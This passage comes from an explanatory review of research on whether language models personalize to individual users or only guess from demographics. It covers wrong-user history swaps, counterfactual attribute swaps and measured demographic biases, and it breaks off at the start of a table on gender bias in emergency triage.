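Average error could miss a small improvement in telling people apart, so Park and colleagues also correlated predictions with choices across people within each game. The correlation averaged 0.04 for predictions based on demographics and 0.11 for those based on interviews and surveys. People's choices on the two occasions correlated at 0.44, so a perfect forecast of their settled tendencies would correlate with a single choice at √0.44, or about 0.66. The personal data helped a little in predicting who was more generous, but the predictions still missed most of what was predictable in principle.

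Part of the error arises because the model's choices were, on average, closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money. Personal data did not change this. Training on other participants' choices lowered the error to 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics, but the trained models predicted the same choice for nearly everyone, so they had mostly learned the typical choice.

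The researchers suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They propose asking people to make hypothetical choices about dividing money, which would be closer to the games, but they haven't tested this.

Models also tend to get more factual questions right than the people they simulate, and personal data did help with this. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated Europeans over 50 using either seven demographic facts or about 175 of the person's own survey answers. Given only demographics, the model got too many financial questions right and rarely said "don't know". The survey answers reduced this problem but did not remove it. They may have helped because answers about health, work and money contain clues about what someone knows, whereas no question in a life-story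 interview closely resembles dividing money with a stranger.

### Predicting later answers from earlier ones

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, May 2026) gives a third estimate, between the other two. The researchers used the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. They gave models information collected before 2023 about 500 people and asked the models to predict those people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. The earlier answers came from one-off surveys on other topics, so the models had to generalize across both time and subject.

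GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person and 50.7% with 34 background facts such as age, household and income. A written summary of the person's earlier answers raised this to 52.1%, and adding the earlier answers most similar in meaning to the new questions raised it to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had different overall scores but similar gains over background facts, of 1.9 and 2.4 points.

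The models did best on questions that most people answer alike and on respondents with common patterns of answers. They did worst on people with rare patterns, for whom personal data should matter most. But rare answers are harder for any method to predict, so the low accuracy doesn't show that personal data helped these people less. Testing that requires comparing how much each person's score improved over the demographic baseline.

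Jia and colleagues also clustered respondents by their real answers and then by their simulated ones. For GPT-5.4, the two sets of clusters matched no better than chance in any condition with personal data. A model can apparently predict slightly more answers correctly and still not reproduce which people resemble each other.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Personal data added 12.4 percentage points over demographics in the GSS study, 2.4 in the Dutch study with GPT-5.4, and almost nothing to the accuracy of the digital twins. The scores aren't directly comparable, but the differences are large enough to need explaining. The table shows how the two largest studies tested possible explanations.

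| Possible explanation | Park and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | GPT-4o gained 12.1 points from personal data, Opus 5.5 gained 12.4 | GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and others did no better than GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.232 |
| Interviews or surveys | 69.4% with interviews, 69.3% with surveys | Surveys only |
| Amount of data | Removing 80% of the interview cut accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1% | A summary one tenth as long did about as well |
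| Near-duplicate questions | Removed 27 of 177 GSS questions and scored the other 150 | Predicted answers to new studies |
| Choice of metric | Correlations across people from 0.11 in the games to 0.76 on yes/no GSS questions | Average correlation across people of 0.197 |
| How closely the data relates to the outcome | No direct test | No direct test |

The choice of model explains little of the gap between predictions from demographics and predictions from interviews and surveys. Moving from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised the demographic score from 56.2% to 60.4% and the score with interviews and surveys from 68.3% to 72.8%, so the gap was about 12 points with both models.

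Neither the use of interviews nor the amount of data explains the difference either. Surveys alone worked as well as interviews on the General Social Survey, and a fifth of an interview gave about three quarters of the gain over demographics.

Part of the disagreement comes from the metric. Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in an earlier version of the GSS study came from correlating each person's answers across questions, so a model could score well by knowing the typical answers. The revision also reports correlations across people, the measure used for the digital twins. These were 0.64 for GSS questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes/no questions. They estimate the correlation between underlying attitudes, so they run higher than ordinary correlations between recorded answers. But for the same people and the same model, the correlation in the games was only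 0.11. All of these correlations were across people, so what the model had to predict clearly made a large difference too.

The remaining explanation, which seems the most likely, is how closely the personal data relates to the outcome. In the GSS study, the survey data included the person's answers to the rest of the same questionnaire, and someone's confidence in one institution is a good predictor of their confidence in another. The interviews contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten more. The digital twins, by contrast, had to predict reactions to a news article or a hiring algorithm from personality scales and reasoning problems.

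Three pieces of indirect evidence support this explanation:

- Conventional statistical models show the same contrast as the language models. Decision trees trained on other people's answers reached 72.6% on the GSS from demographics and the person's other survey answers, while XGBoost stayed below a correlation of 0.29 in the digital-twin study. The difference therefore lies mostly in what the data can reveal.
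- Within the GSS study, interviews predicted work, background and religion better, while survey answers predicted attitudes better. Each kind of data worked best on the questions it most resembled.
- The digital twins did relatively well on outcomes related to personality, which more than half of their 500 questions covered, and relatively badly on political ones.

A direct test would use both sets of personal data to predict both sets of outcomes for the same people. Park and colleagues have not released their interviews publicly, for privacy reasons, so outside researchers can't easily include them in such a test.

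Differences in the demographic profile may also contribute. The profile had five attributes in the GSS study, 14 in the digital-twin study and 34 in the Dutch study. A profile that includes income, household and religious attendance is harder to beat than one that doesn't, so the 12.4-point gain might be smaller against a fuller profile.

### When a demographic profile makes predictions worse

A gain over demographics can also be misleading if the model uses the demographic profile badly. If telling a model that a user is a woman moves its predictions away from what women say, then adding her history might look useful only because it corrects that error.

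Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether giving a model a demographic profile brings its ratings closer to those of the group named in the profile. They had 23 open-weight models rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, first without a profile and then with one such as "Black" or "woman". For each text, they scored from 0 to 1 how similar the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings were to the ratings given by members of the group. They measured a profile's effect as the change in this score.

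Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding profiles moved base models, which are trained only to predict text, closer to every group. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, moved closer to men and White raters but further from women and from Black and Asian raters, so the average effect was close to zero. The largest losses were for offensiveness, where naming the group reduced similarity to Black raters by 0.074 and to Black women by 0.087.

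The table compares real group differences with the changes that profiles caused in instruction-tuned models. Average ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and rating task | Group's real difference from the overall average | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
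| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated the real difference for Black raters, showed a difference for women that didn't exist, and got the direction wrong for Asian raters' views of politeness. Closer similarity to a group's ratings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned how that group differs from others. The models generally rated emails as less polite than people did (0.38 compared with 0.58). Most profiles raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings even for groups that gave lower ratings than average.

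These results show that a score from a prompt containing demographics can understate what demographics reveal, though they concern whole groups and don't show how well a profile predicts any individual. A fairer demographic baseline is the group's actual average or a model trained on other people's answers. The GSS study included a trained baseline, and personal data still improved predictions over it.

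Orlikowski and colleagues provide another trained baseline, using the collection of ratings from which Occhipinti and colleagues took their three tasks. The full collection has 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people and includes two other tasks, rating the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. An ID number for each rater helped far more than demographics on all five tasks, over 30 training runs each. A smaller check with another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern.

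Recognizing raters helped most on texts that people disagreed about. Orlikowski and colleagues grouped the texts by how much their ratings varied and measured how far the predicted spread of ratings was from the real one. Rater IDs made little difference on texts that people rated alike, but brought the predicted spread much closer to the real one on texts that divided them. Individual signal should appear on the divisive texts, since a model can predict the ratings people agree on by learning the typical rating.

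Not every study of raters agrees. In work by Fleisig and colleagues from 2023, demographics improved predictions, but rater IDs made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflict, but leave the question to future work.

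## What does it show when another person's history works as well?

A wrong-user control replaces the user's history with another person's and measures how much the score changes. It needs no demographic profiles, so researchers can run it on benchmarks that lack them, such as LaMP. A lower score does not by itself show that the model had learned the person, because a random stranger's history usually covers different topics. Suppose the first runner asks for advice on shoes, and the model gets a retired accountant's questions about tax instead of her messages about running. Its answer may get worse because the running messages are gone, even if it never used her dislike of explanations.

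### Whose history should replace the user's?

Testers can reduce this problem by choosing a replacement that has more in common with the user's own history.

| Replacement history | What it shares with the user's own | What can still lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random user | Format only | Differences in topic, group or individual preferences |
| Stranger from the same demographic group | Group membership | Differences in topic or individual preferences |
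| Similar user, matched on past content | Most topics, and perhaps some tastes | Smaller differences in topic, and individual preferences |
| Composite of several people's records, matched on content | Nearly all topics | Individual preferences, or the mixture of several people's habits |

The most direct test of demographic guessing is to replace a person's history with that of a stranger from the same demographic group. If a model uses a history only to infer that the writer is a 34-year-old Canadian woman, another 34-year-old Canadian woman's history should lead it to the same guess, and the swap should not change the score on average. The score could also stay the same because the model ignores histories altogether, so the test needs a comparison with no history as well. If the swap lowers the score, the model was using something beyond group membership, though that could still be the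 topic of the history. The best replacement history therefore comes from someone in the same group who has written about similar things.

Even this swap exaggerates how much a person's own history helps, because the stranger's history can mislead the model. In the earlier example of partial pooling, the model's prediction of the first runner's settled preference was off by 2.5 points when it had only her group's average, and by half a point after four of her answers. Given four answers from the second runner that average 6, it would predict 5.7 and be off by 3.7. The swap therefore adds 3.2 points of error, although her own history had removed only 2.

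The same thing happens on average. Let *V* be the variance of people's lasting differences from their group's average, and *w* the partial-pooling weight on the history. Leaving out noise in the answer to be predicted, the mean squared errors are:

- own history: *V*(1 − *w*)
- group average only: *V*
- same-group stranger's history: *V*(1 + *w*)

If the model gives the stranger's history as much weight as it would the user's own, the swap penalty is 2*wV*, twice the real gain over a demographic guess. A tester should therefore report the gain over a demographic baseline separately from the swap penalty.

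The same-group swap seems to be missing from published work. Romanova and colleagues compare the replacement controls in six studies, including their own, and none chose donors by demographic group. Zhong and colleagues swapped survey answers between people in the same group to set a human baseline, but they never gave a model the other person's history. *Answering the persona, not the person* pairs model answers with those of real respondents who have the same characteristics, and it also involves no histories.

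The Community Alignment Dataset contains conversations in which different people opened with the same message. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used these to build sets of four conversations on one topic, written by a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. The study placed real conversations from this and other sources before a prompt and varied who had written them. A same-group test could use the dataset to find two people from one group who opened with the same message.

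### Swapping histories in news categorization

Romanova and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the wrong-user control, using donors matched on content. Their main task comes from an older version of LaMP, in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories, given six of the user's past articles as a history. They tested 1,605 articles from 323 users. They kept the language model, Qwen2.5-3B, fixed and trained a smaller network to compress each history into eight vectors that the language model takes as input.

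To find similar users, they paired each person with another so that the total similarity of the paired histories was as high as possible. On a scale where 1 means identical content, the average similarity was 0.900, compared with 0.834 for random pairs. They built each composite from six articles read by other users, chosen so that the articles' average content was as close as possible to that of the user's own six. This raised the similarity to 0.948. A stricter composite also matched the category of each article it replaced, and drew on about six people per history. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

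| History given to the model | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4% | – |
| Composite matched on text and categories | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| Only the category labels of the user's own articles | 76.7% | 2.7 |
| Similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, hidden only during the test | 74.5% | 4.8 |
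| Random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| Only the category labels of a random user's articles | 68.0% | 11.4 |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowers the score by 10.1 points, but the user's own history adds only 2.3 points over a model that never had a history. Most of the drop is therefore harm done by the wrong history.

The harm from using another person's history comes largely from the topic. When the model got only the six category names, without article text, the user's own labels beat a random user's by 8.7 points, which is 86% of the gap with full histories. The model wasn't just choosing the most common label in the history, since that rule is right only 43.6% of the time. The 86% is a rough guide to how much categories matter, because the model had never seen bare labels in training.

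Whether a user's own history worked better than a similar user's depended on which of them included the new article's category. The user's own history did better by 9.6 points when only it included the category, and by 3.0 points when both did. When only the similar user's history included the category, that history did better by 4.6 points, so for those articles a matching topic mattered more than whose history it was.

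The composites nearly eliminated the gap. When they matched the user's history in both categories and text, the user's own history was 0.9 points better, and whether that difference exceeds chance depends on how the interval is calculated. But such a small gap doesn't show that the model was guessing from demographics, because a composite copies the user's choice of topics, which can distinguish them from others of the same age and sex.

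### Why hiding the history exaggerates its value

Researchers often measure how much a history helps by training a model with histories and then removing the history at test time. In this experiment, that method gives a gain of 4.8 points, about twice the 2.3-point gain over a model trained without histories.

The difference arises because a model trained with histories can come to depend on them. Suppose an article about a budget debate comes from a user whose past articles are mostly about politics. Both the article and the history point to politics, so the model can learn to rely partly on the history and less on the article. Hiding the history at test time removes that information without retraining the model to use the article alone. The model trained without histories had learned to use the article alone, and it scored 2.6 points higher than the one whose history was hidden.

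The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. A similar user's history appears to help by 1.2 points compared with hiding the history, but to hurt by 1.3 points compared with the model trained without a history.

### Do the results hold for new users?

Because the main test used only known users, Romanova and colleagues also split the users into two halves, trained models on each half and tested them on both. The table shows, with 95% intervals, how many points better the model did with the user's own history than with each alternative.

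| Alternative | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| History hidden during the test | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite matched on text | 0.6 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Composite matched on text and categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

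For new users, the models do no clearly better with the user's own history than with a similar user's, or even with the history hidden. Swapping in a random user's history still lowers the score by 7.9 points, which on its own would look like strong evidence of personalization. The intervals don't rule out a small real benefit from the user's own history, and each of these models learned from only half the users.

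The model may do better on known users partly because it recognizes them, as with the rater ID numbers that Orlikowski and colleagues added to prompts. In another experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained the model after replacing each user's history with that of a similar user, always the same one for a given user. Accuracy was 78.9%, close to the 79.4% from training on people's own histories. When they gave this model the users' real histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The similar user's history could serve as an ID because it always appeared with the same user, although the model may also have learned from the kinds of articles in that history.

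An average can't show which users benefit, either. The tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total difference between using people's own histories and using random ones. This doesn't establish that history matters mainly to a small minority, because each person had only about five test articles. When the researchers simulated data in which history had the same effect on everyone, the effects looked almost as concentrated.

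### How far does the news result generalize?

The same ordering of own, similar, hidden and random histories appeared with a smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters, and when the researchers put the histories into the prompt as text without training the model. With the histories in the prompt, accuracy was 66.2% for the user's own history, 63.9% for a similar user's, 60.7% for none and 58.3% for a random user's.

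On four more LaMP tasks, which involved citations, product ratings, headlines and paper titles, a random user's history worked about as well as the user's own. In a small test on tagging films for new users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own histories, 50.1% with a similar user's and 49.6% with a random user's, so it made no visible difference whose history the model saw. Accuracy fell to 45.1% when the history was hidden. Either having some history helped or hiding it disrupted the model, and the test can't show which because it included no model trained without histories. It also used only one training run.

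A history can also change a score by disrupting the answer's format. When the researchers gave an untrained model product-rating histories as text, its average error rose from 0.75 stars with no history to 1.03 with the user's own history and 1.57 with a random user's. Most of the increase came from outputs that were not valid ratings. Among valid ratings, the error stayed close to 0.7 in every condition. A tester who doesn't check the outputs could mistake the gap between 1.03 and 1.57 for knowledge of the user.

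These experiments used small models and histories of six items, and only the news task showed a clear penalty. Larger models might extract more from longer histories. Still, the results show that a random-user penalty can be large when the personal benefit is close to zero. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in systems that recommend videos by giving each user personal weights on different kinds of information. Shuffling the weights between users lowered the score by about 1.2 percentage points in some versions. But the personal weights did not especially help the least active users, who should have needed them most, and on one dataset four of six versions served those users significantly worse.

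### When a similar person's history does the most harm

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) found the opposite relationship between similarity and harm. It used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. The model had to pick which of ten candidate replies had persuaded the poster. For each poster, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights on past posts and replies, and had the model summarize the poster's views. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full method ranked the right reply first 22.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% without personalization.

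They then replaced both the weights and the summary with those of another author, chosen by how similar the two authors' past posts were. Every replacement lowered performance. The drop was largest with the most similar authors and shrank as the replacements became less similar.

Their explanation is that two people who write about the same subjects may find very different arguments persuasive. A similar author's weights seem relevant to the post, so the model confidently applies the wrong preferences, whereas it falls back on general knowledge when the weights come from a dissimilar author and have little to do with the post. This could also explain why the result differs for news categorization, where the history of a person with the same interests helps predict the category. On Change My View, two people interested in gun policy may still disagree about what counts as a good argument.

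If the explanation is right, the result is better evidence of individual signal than a drop after a random swap, because if topic differences caused the drop, the least similar authors' histories would do the most harm. However, the test covers only 133 posts by 41 authors, so a score of 22.6% has a standard error of about 3.6 points even if the posts are independent. The most-similar condition also used one donor per author, while the other conditions each averaged two, so chance affected it more. And because the researchers replaced the weights and the summary together, it's unclear which carried the personal information.

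The authors' demographics are unknown too. A similar poster might be from another country or generation, so some of the harm could come from applying the wrong group's preferences.

### Replacing one record at a time

Swapping a whole history changes many things at once. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces single records with matched ones from other users. Each record has a context, such as the description of a film, and an action, such as the tag the user gave it. The replacement matches the original on task, context, length, date where available, and relevance to the current request. The matching ignores the action, so the replacement keeps the topic but shows what somebody else did.

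To score a history, they calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the user's real answer. The gain from a record is how much this score rises when they add the record to the rest of the history. They calculate the gain for the user's own record and for three replacements, and then combine them:

*specificity = max(0, own gain) − average of max(0, replacement gain)*

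Suppose the user's record adds 0.03 and the three replacements add 0.02, 0.01 and −0.06. The formula counts the harmful replacement as zero, so the replacements average 0.01 and the specificity is 0.02. Counting the harm in full would double the specificity to 0.04, but only by crediting the user's record because a stranger's record was misleading. A history's specificity is the average over its records, or zero if the whole history helps no more than an empty one.

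Liu and colleagues use this measure to train ENOUGH, a system that selects records for each request and stops when adding more would not be worthwhile. They tested several replacements for the selected records on six LaMP tasks. The gains below are relative to using no history. The quality index combines the six tasks, with the result for the user's own records set to 100.

| Records given to the model | Gain in log-probability per token | Quality index |
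|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.041 | 100.0 |
| Other users', matched on content | 0.024 | 99.1 |
| Contexts paired with the wrong actions | 0.018 | 98.7 |
| Random other users' | 0.012 | 98.5 |
| Same contents with reassigned owners | 0.011 | 98.6 |
| Another user's whole history | 0.005 | 98.0 |

Replacing a person's records with matched records from other people removes 41% of the gain. The rest seems to come from seeing how someone handled a similar item, regardless of who it was. Replacing the whole history removes 88%, which on its own would suggest that nearly all of the gain was personal. In earlier work cited by Romanova and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also gave models relevant records from other users, which helped on two LaMP tasks but hurt on four.

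The 41% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary retrieval, because ENOUGH favours records that it predicts will be specific to the user. But the comparison leaves out the 12.5% of selected records that didn't have three good enough matches. Records that reflect unusual interests may be the hardest to match, so the test could miss some of the most personal ones. The replacements could also come from people of a different age or sex, so some of the 41% may reflect what the user's group tends to do. Also matching on group membership would make this a same-group test.

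Another control is to shuffle the ratings among the items in each person's history. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) does this for coats and films. The shuffled history still shows which items the person rated and how generous they are on average, but not which ones they liked. A model that predicts just as well from the shuffled history hasn't learned the person's tastes in coats or films, even if it predicts better from the person's history than from a random user's.

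Liu and colleagues also had three annotators judge outputs for 200 headlines and 200 reworded tweets. The annotators saw the user's history and compared ENOUGH's output with that of PURPLE, another method for selecting records, without knowing which was which. They found ENOUGH's output more consistent with the user's style in about 61% of judgments and less consistent in about 18%, with the rest tied. Agreement between annotators was moderate. Because both methods used the user's own history, this comparison didn't test whether people can tell an output based on that history from one based on a stranger's.

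### Matching outputs to their owners

The tester can also run the wrong-user control in reverse. The model gets each person's own history, and the tester tries to match its outputs to a set of people from the same demographic group. If the model has only guessed from the group, the tester should do no better than chance, which is 5% with 20 people. Because the model never gets the wrong person's history, any harm from a misleading history can't inflate the result.

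An answer that mentions the first runner's old knee injury is easy to match to her history, but the match shows only that the model repeated a detail. Comparing predictions with answers the model has never seen is a better test, because outputs that differ in the wrong direction then count as mistakes.

For two people and one question, the expected success rate follows from the within-group correlation *r*. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, the tester matches the pair correctly with probability

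*½ + arcsin(r) / π*

With one question, a correlation of 0.15 gives a matching rate of 54.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 66.7%. Combining 50 independent questions, each with a correlation of 0.15, raises the rate to about 85%. A tester can therefore identify people quite reliably from a model that predicts each answer poorly, so any report of the matching rate needs to include the number of questions and candidates.

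Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, ran a matching test on 75 well-known personas played by models, 40 of them fictional characters and 35 real public figures. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire about itself, then chose what to do in 30 everyday situations and wrote 18 longer answers. The researchers scored everything on the same six traits and checked whose self-description best fitted each persona's behaviour.

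The right persona was the best match 15% of the time for the chosen actions and 10% for the written answers, compared with 1.3% by chance. These are averages over 20 combinations of model and persona description. On average, the right persona ranked in the top 14% of candidates for the actions and the top 20% for the written answers. The researchers repeated the test on personas built from the conversations of 100 ordinary users in each of two public chat collections. From the chosen actions, they correctly identified 9% of the personas in one collection and 8% in the other, compared with 1% by chance.

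The candidates didn't have to share a demographic group, so differences in age, sex or background could have helped with the matching. The same model produced the self-descriptions and the behaviour, so if it inferred a stereotyped personality from a conversation and acted on it consistently, the test would count the match as correct. Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. When the well-known personas were based on dialogue alone, their self-descriptions correlated at only about 0.30 with personality ratings from an online community, compared with 0.95 when the prompt stated the traits. A test of personalization would instead compare the model's predictions with real people's answers, and restrict the candidates to people of the same age, sex and country.

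Models' answers may also vary in fewer independent ways than people's do. *Answering the persona, not the person* compares 12,442 people's answers to 15 survey questions with the answers models gave from matching demographic descriptions. The people's answers varied along the equivalent of 9.7 independent dimensions, compared with 5.0 for Gemini's and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini's. If a model with access to histories shows the same narrowing, 50 questions will separate its users less well than the calculation for independent questions suggests.

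## What does it show when only a demographic attribute is changed?

A counterfactual attribute swap keeps a person's history and changes one demographic attribute, such as age or sex, whereas a wrong-user control replaces the history. If the output changes consistently after the swap, the cause must be the attribute or the words that conveyed it.

### How to run a swap

Suppose the first runner asks for a training plan, and the assistant's prompt also contains some of her past messages and the line "The user is a 34-year-old woman". To test the effect of age, a tester would:

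1. Keep the request, the past messages and the model's settings fixed.
2. Change 34 to 75, along with any wording that has to change with it.
3. Run both versions many times, because most models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.
4. Compare the two sets of answers on something measurable, such as their length, and check that they differ by more than repeat runs of a single version do.
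5. Repeat the procedure with other requests and other users.

Without repeat runs, a tester can find an effect that isn't there. If a model gives a short answer half the time whatever the user's age, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in 50% of pairs. A tester who only counts disagreements between prompts that differ only in the user's age will attribute all of them to age. Comparing the average for each age is safer, because random variation is equally likely to push the difference either way.

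*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested the career advice of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 30 prompts, each in eight versions that varied the user's age, gender and nationality. Averages over the 30 prompts can reveal a consistent tendency, such as GPT-4's more frequent hedging with younger men. But because each model answered each version only once, the study can't show how much the advice would have varied if the same user had asked twice.

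Long answers are harder to compare, since they can differ in wording but give the same advice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) take the answer written for a man and change its gendered words to refer to a woman. A reward model then scores this edited answer and the answer written for a woman under the same prompt. Both need the same prompt because the prompt also affects the score. The reward model scored identical answers higher under the male prompt than the female one in 73.8% of comparisons, and higher under the white prompt than the black one in 69.0%.

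A consistent change in the output shows that the demographic label affects it, but the model may be using the person's history as well. Finding no change doesn't show that the model has learned the person, because a model that uses no information about its users would give the same result. The output might also stay the same because the model had already inferred the user's age from the messages, or the tester might miss a change in tone by asking a yes-or-no question.

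### Varying the label and the evidence together

To distinguish these cases, the tester has to vary the individual evidence as well as the label. The simplest design has two labels and two levels of evidence, which makes four conditions. This table lists invented probabilities that an assistant will give a short technical answer in each condition.

| | 25-year-old | 75-year-old | Effect of the label |
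|---|---|---|---|
| User has asked for short technical answers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| User has not asked for them | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Effect of the evidence | 0.20 | 0.30 | |

On average, changing the label shifts the probability by 0.35, and changing the evidence shifts it by 0.25. An ordinary attribute swap would cover only one row of the table, so it would reveal an age effect but not that the assistant also responds to requests.

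When the user hasn't asked for short technical answers, the 0.40 gap between ages 25 and 75 is a demographic guess, and its accuracy depends on how much people of those ages really differ. When the user has asked for them, the 0.30 gap is stereotyping, because age still has a large effect even though the user has stated a preference. A 75-year-old who asks for short technical answers is less likely to get one (0.50) than a 25-year-old who never mentioned them (0.60).

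Partial pooling offers a benchmark for how quickly the label's effect should fade. If the label makes a difference of *D* when there is no evidence, then after *n* observations of the person it should make a difference of

*D* × *k* / (*n* + *k*)

With *k* = 1, a gap of 0.40 should shrink to 0.20 after one observation, 0.08 after four and 0.04 after nine. The invented assistant's gap shrinks only to 0.30 after an explicit request. That would be reasonable if requests were mostly noise (*k* = 3), but people who ask for short answers usually want them.

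Measuring how much the label effect fades takes many runs. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the average label effect of 0.35 has a standard error of 0.045, but the drop from 0.40 to 0.30 has a standard error of 0.09, almost as large as the drop itself. Detecting the drop with 80% probability would take about 635 runs per condition.

The evidence effect may not show that the model has inferred anything about the person, because a model can simply follow an explicit request. A harder test would use indirect evidence, such as the first runner's habit of interrupting explanations, and compare the assistant's answers with what she later chose. Without her real choices, the design shows which information changes the output, but not whether the output gets closer to what she wants.

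Few studies vary both a person's demographics and the other information the model has about them. Zhong and colleagues varied the demographic profile and the dialogue separately. *Whose Norms?* (2026) comes closer to a two-by-two design, which varies them together. In this study, a model decides whether someone in a described scenario should follow a cultural norm or a personal preference. In one example, a man prefers to use his left hand, and the model chose his preference when he was younger but custom when he was older. Demographic information made some models stricter about norms and others more permissive.

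### When two explanations fit the same history

A user's history can be ambiguous even without a demographic label. If the user always picks options that share both a value and a writing style, either could explain the choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models attribute such choices to the value or the style. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user between two AI agents. For example, the chosen agent might always avoid harm and use formal language, while the rejected one always puts justice first and uses informal language.

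The test question then broke the link by asking the model to predict whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. Across nine models, the newest from April 2025, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model was significantly below 50%. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised this to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

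The users were invented and their past choices fitted both explanations equally well, so the 30% doesn't measure accuracy. A real person with the same record might simply like formal language. Forty examples worked no better than five because each extra example also supported both explanations. Human participants expected the user to follow the value in 91% of trials, but the researchers had told them what the user valued. The models had the harder task of working it out from the choices, and the researchers didn't test people on that.

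The result still matters for personalization because it shows that a model can fit a person's whole record but generalize from the wrong part. The same design could test whether a model relies on a demographic label or on individual evidence. The history would show a 75-year-old making only choices that the model predicts for people that age. The test would then offer a choice where the person's own pattern and the age stereotype lead to different predictions.

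### Names, explicit labels and histories

A tester also has to decide how to convey the attribute. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement such as "I am a woman", placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The other two used conversation histories, one set from real people in PRISM and the other written by language models for PersonaMem-v2.

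Seven models answered 1,666 questions on subjects such as health, law, salaries and moral dilemmas. The researchers tested whether results differed by age, gender or race on each of eight tasks, giving 24 tests for each way of conveying the attribute. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in 1 of the 24 tests, histories by real people in 9, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. A tester's conclusion about whether these models treat groups differently would therefore depend heavily on how the test conveyed the attribute.

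The direction of the difference could also change. On the moral dilemmas and a political writing task, conversation histories often gave higher results for Black users than for White users, while explicit labels gave the reverse. Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit labels may have had such a strong effect because models take them as a sign that the user wants a personalized answer. Someone who starts a question with "I am 75" often wants their age considered.

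The six methods' results correlate at 0.91 to 0.96, which makes the methods look more consistent. But these correlations are calculated across different questions, so typical answers inflate them, as they do a correlation across one person's survey answers.

The nine differences with real histories may not reflect demographics. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, so an apparent age effect could come from the topics, as in a wrong-user control. Their tests also treated each model response as a separate observation.

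*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured each cue's effect against a prompt with no cue. The effects for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 on average when the type of cue was the same, but the effects of different types of cue for the same group correlated at only 0.66. The study concludes that how a prompt signals identity matters more than which group it signals.

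Part of the 0.98 probably comes from adding any cue. A note that the user's name is Tyrone makes the prompt longer and gives the model a name, but so would a note with a White-sounding name. A swap should therefore compare two labels, rather than a label with no label. The same study also made this comparison and found that the choice of cue could reverse the result. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite results about which racial group got the better outcome. The count was the same for gender.

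No single cue is best. An explicit label changes little besides the attribute, but users rarely write one. Histories and dialect are closer to real use, but they also change the prompt's length, topic or grammar. The study recommends using several cues and reporting the result for each instead of an average.

### Separating a name from a gender in emergency triage

A name and a stated gender usually change together, so swapping both can't show which one matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tried to separate their effects using records from a Boston emergency department. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The two cases in each of 9,346 pairs had the same symptoms, vital signs, age and medications but different genders and first names. The study also tested a version without name, age or gender.

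In the table, a ratio above 1 means that when the two ratings differed, the model more often rated the woman as less urgent.

| Model | Ratings that differed, name and gender swapped | Ratings that differed, identity removed | Ratio, swapped | Ratio, identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
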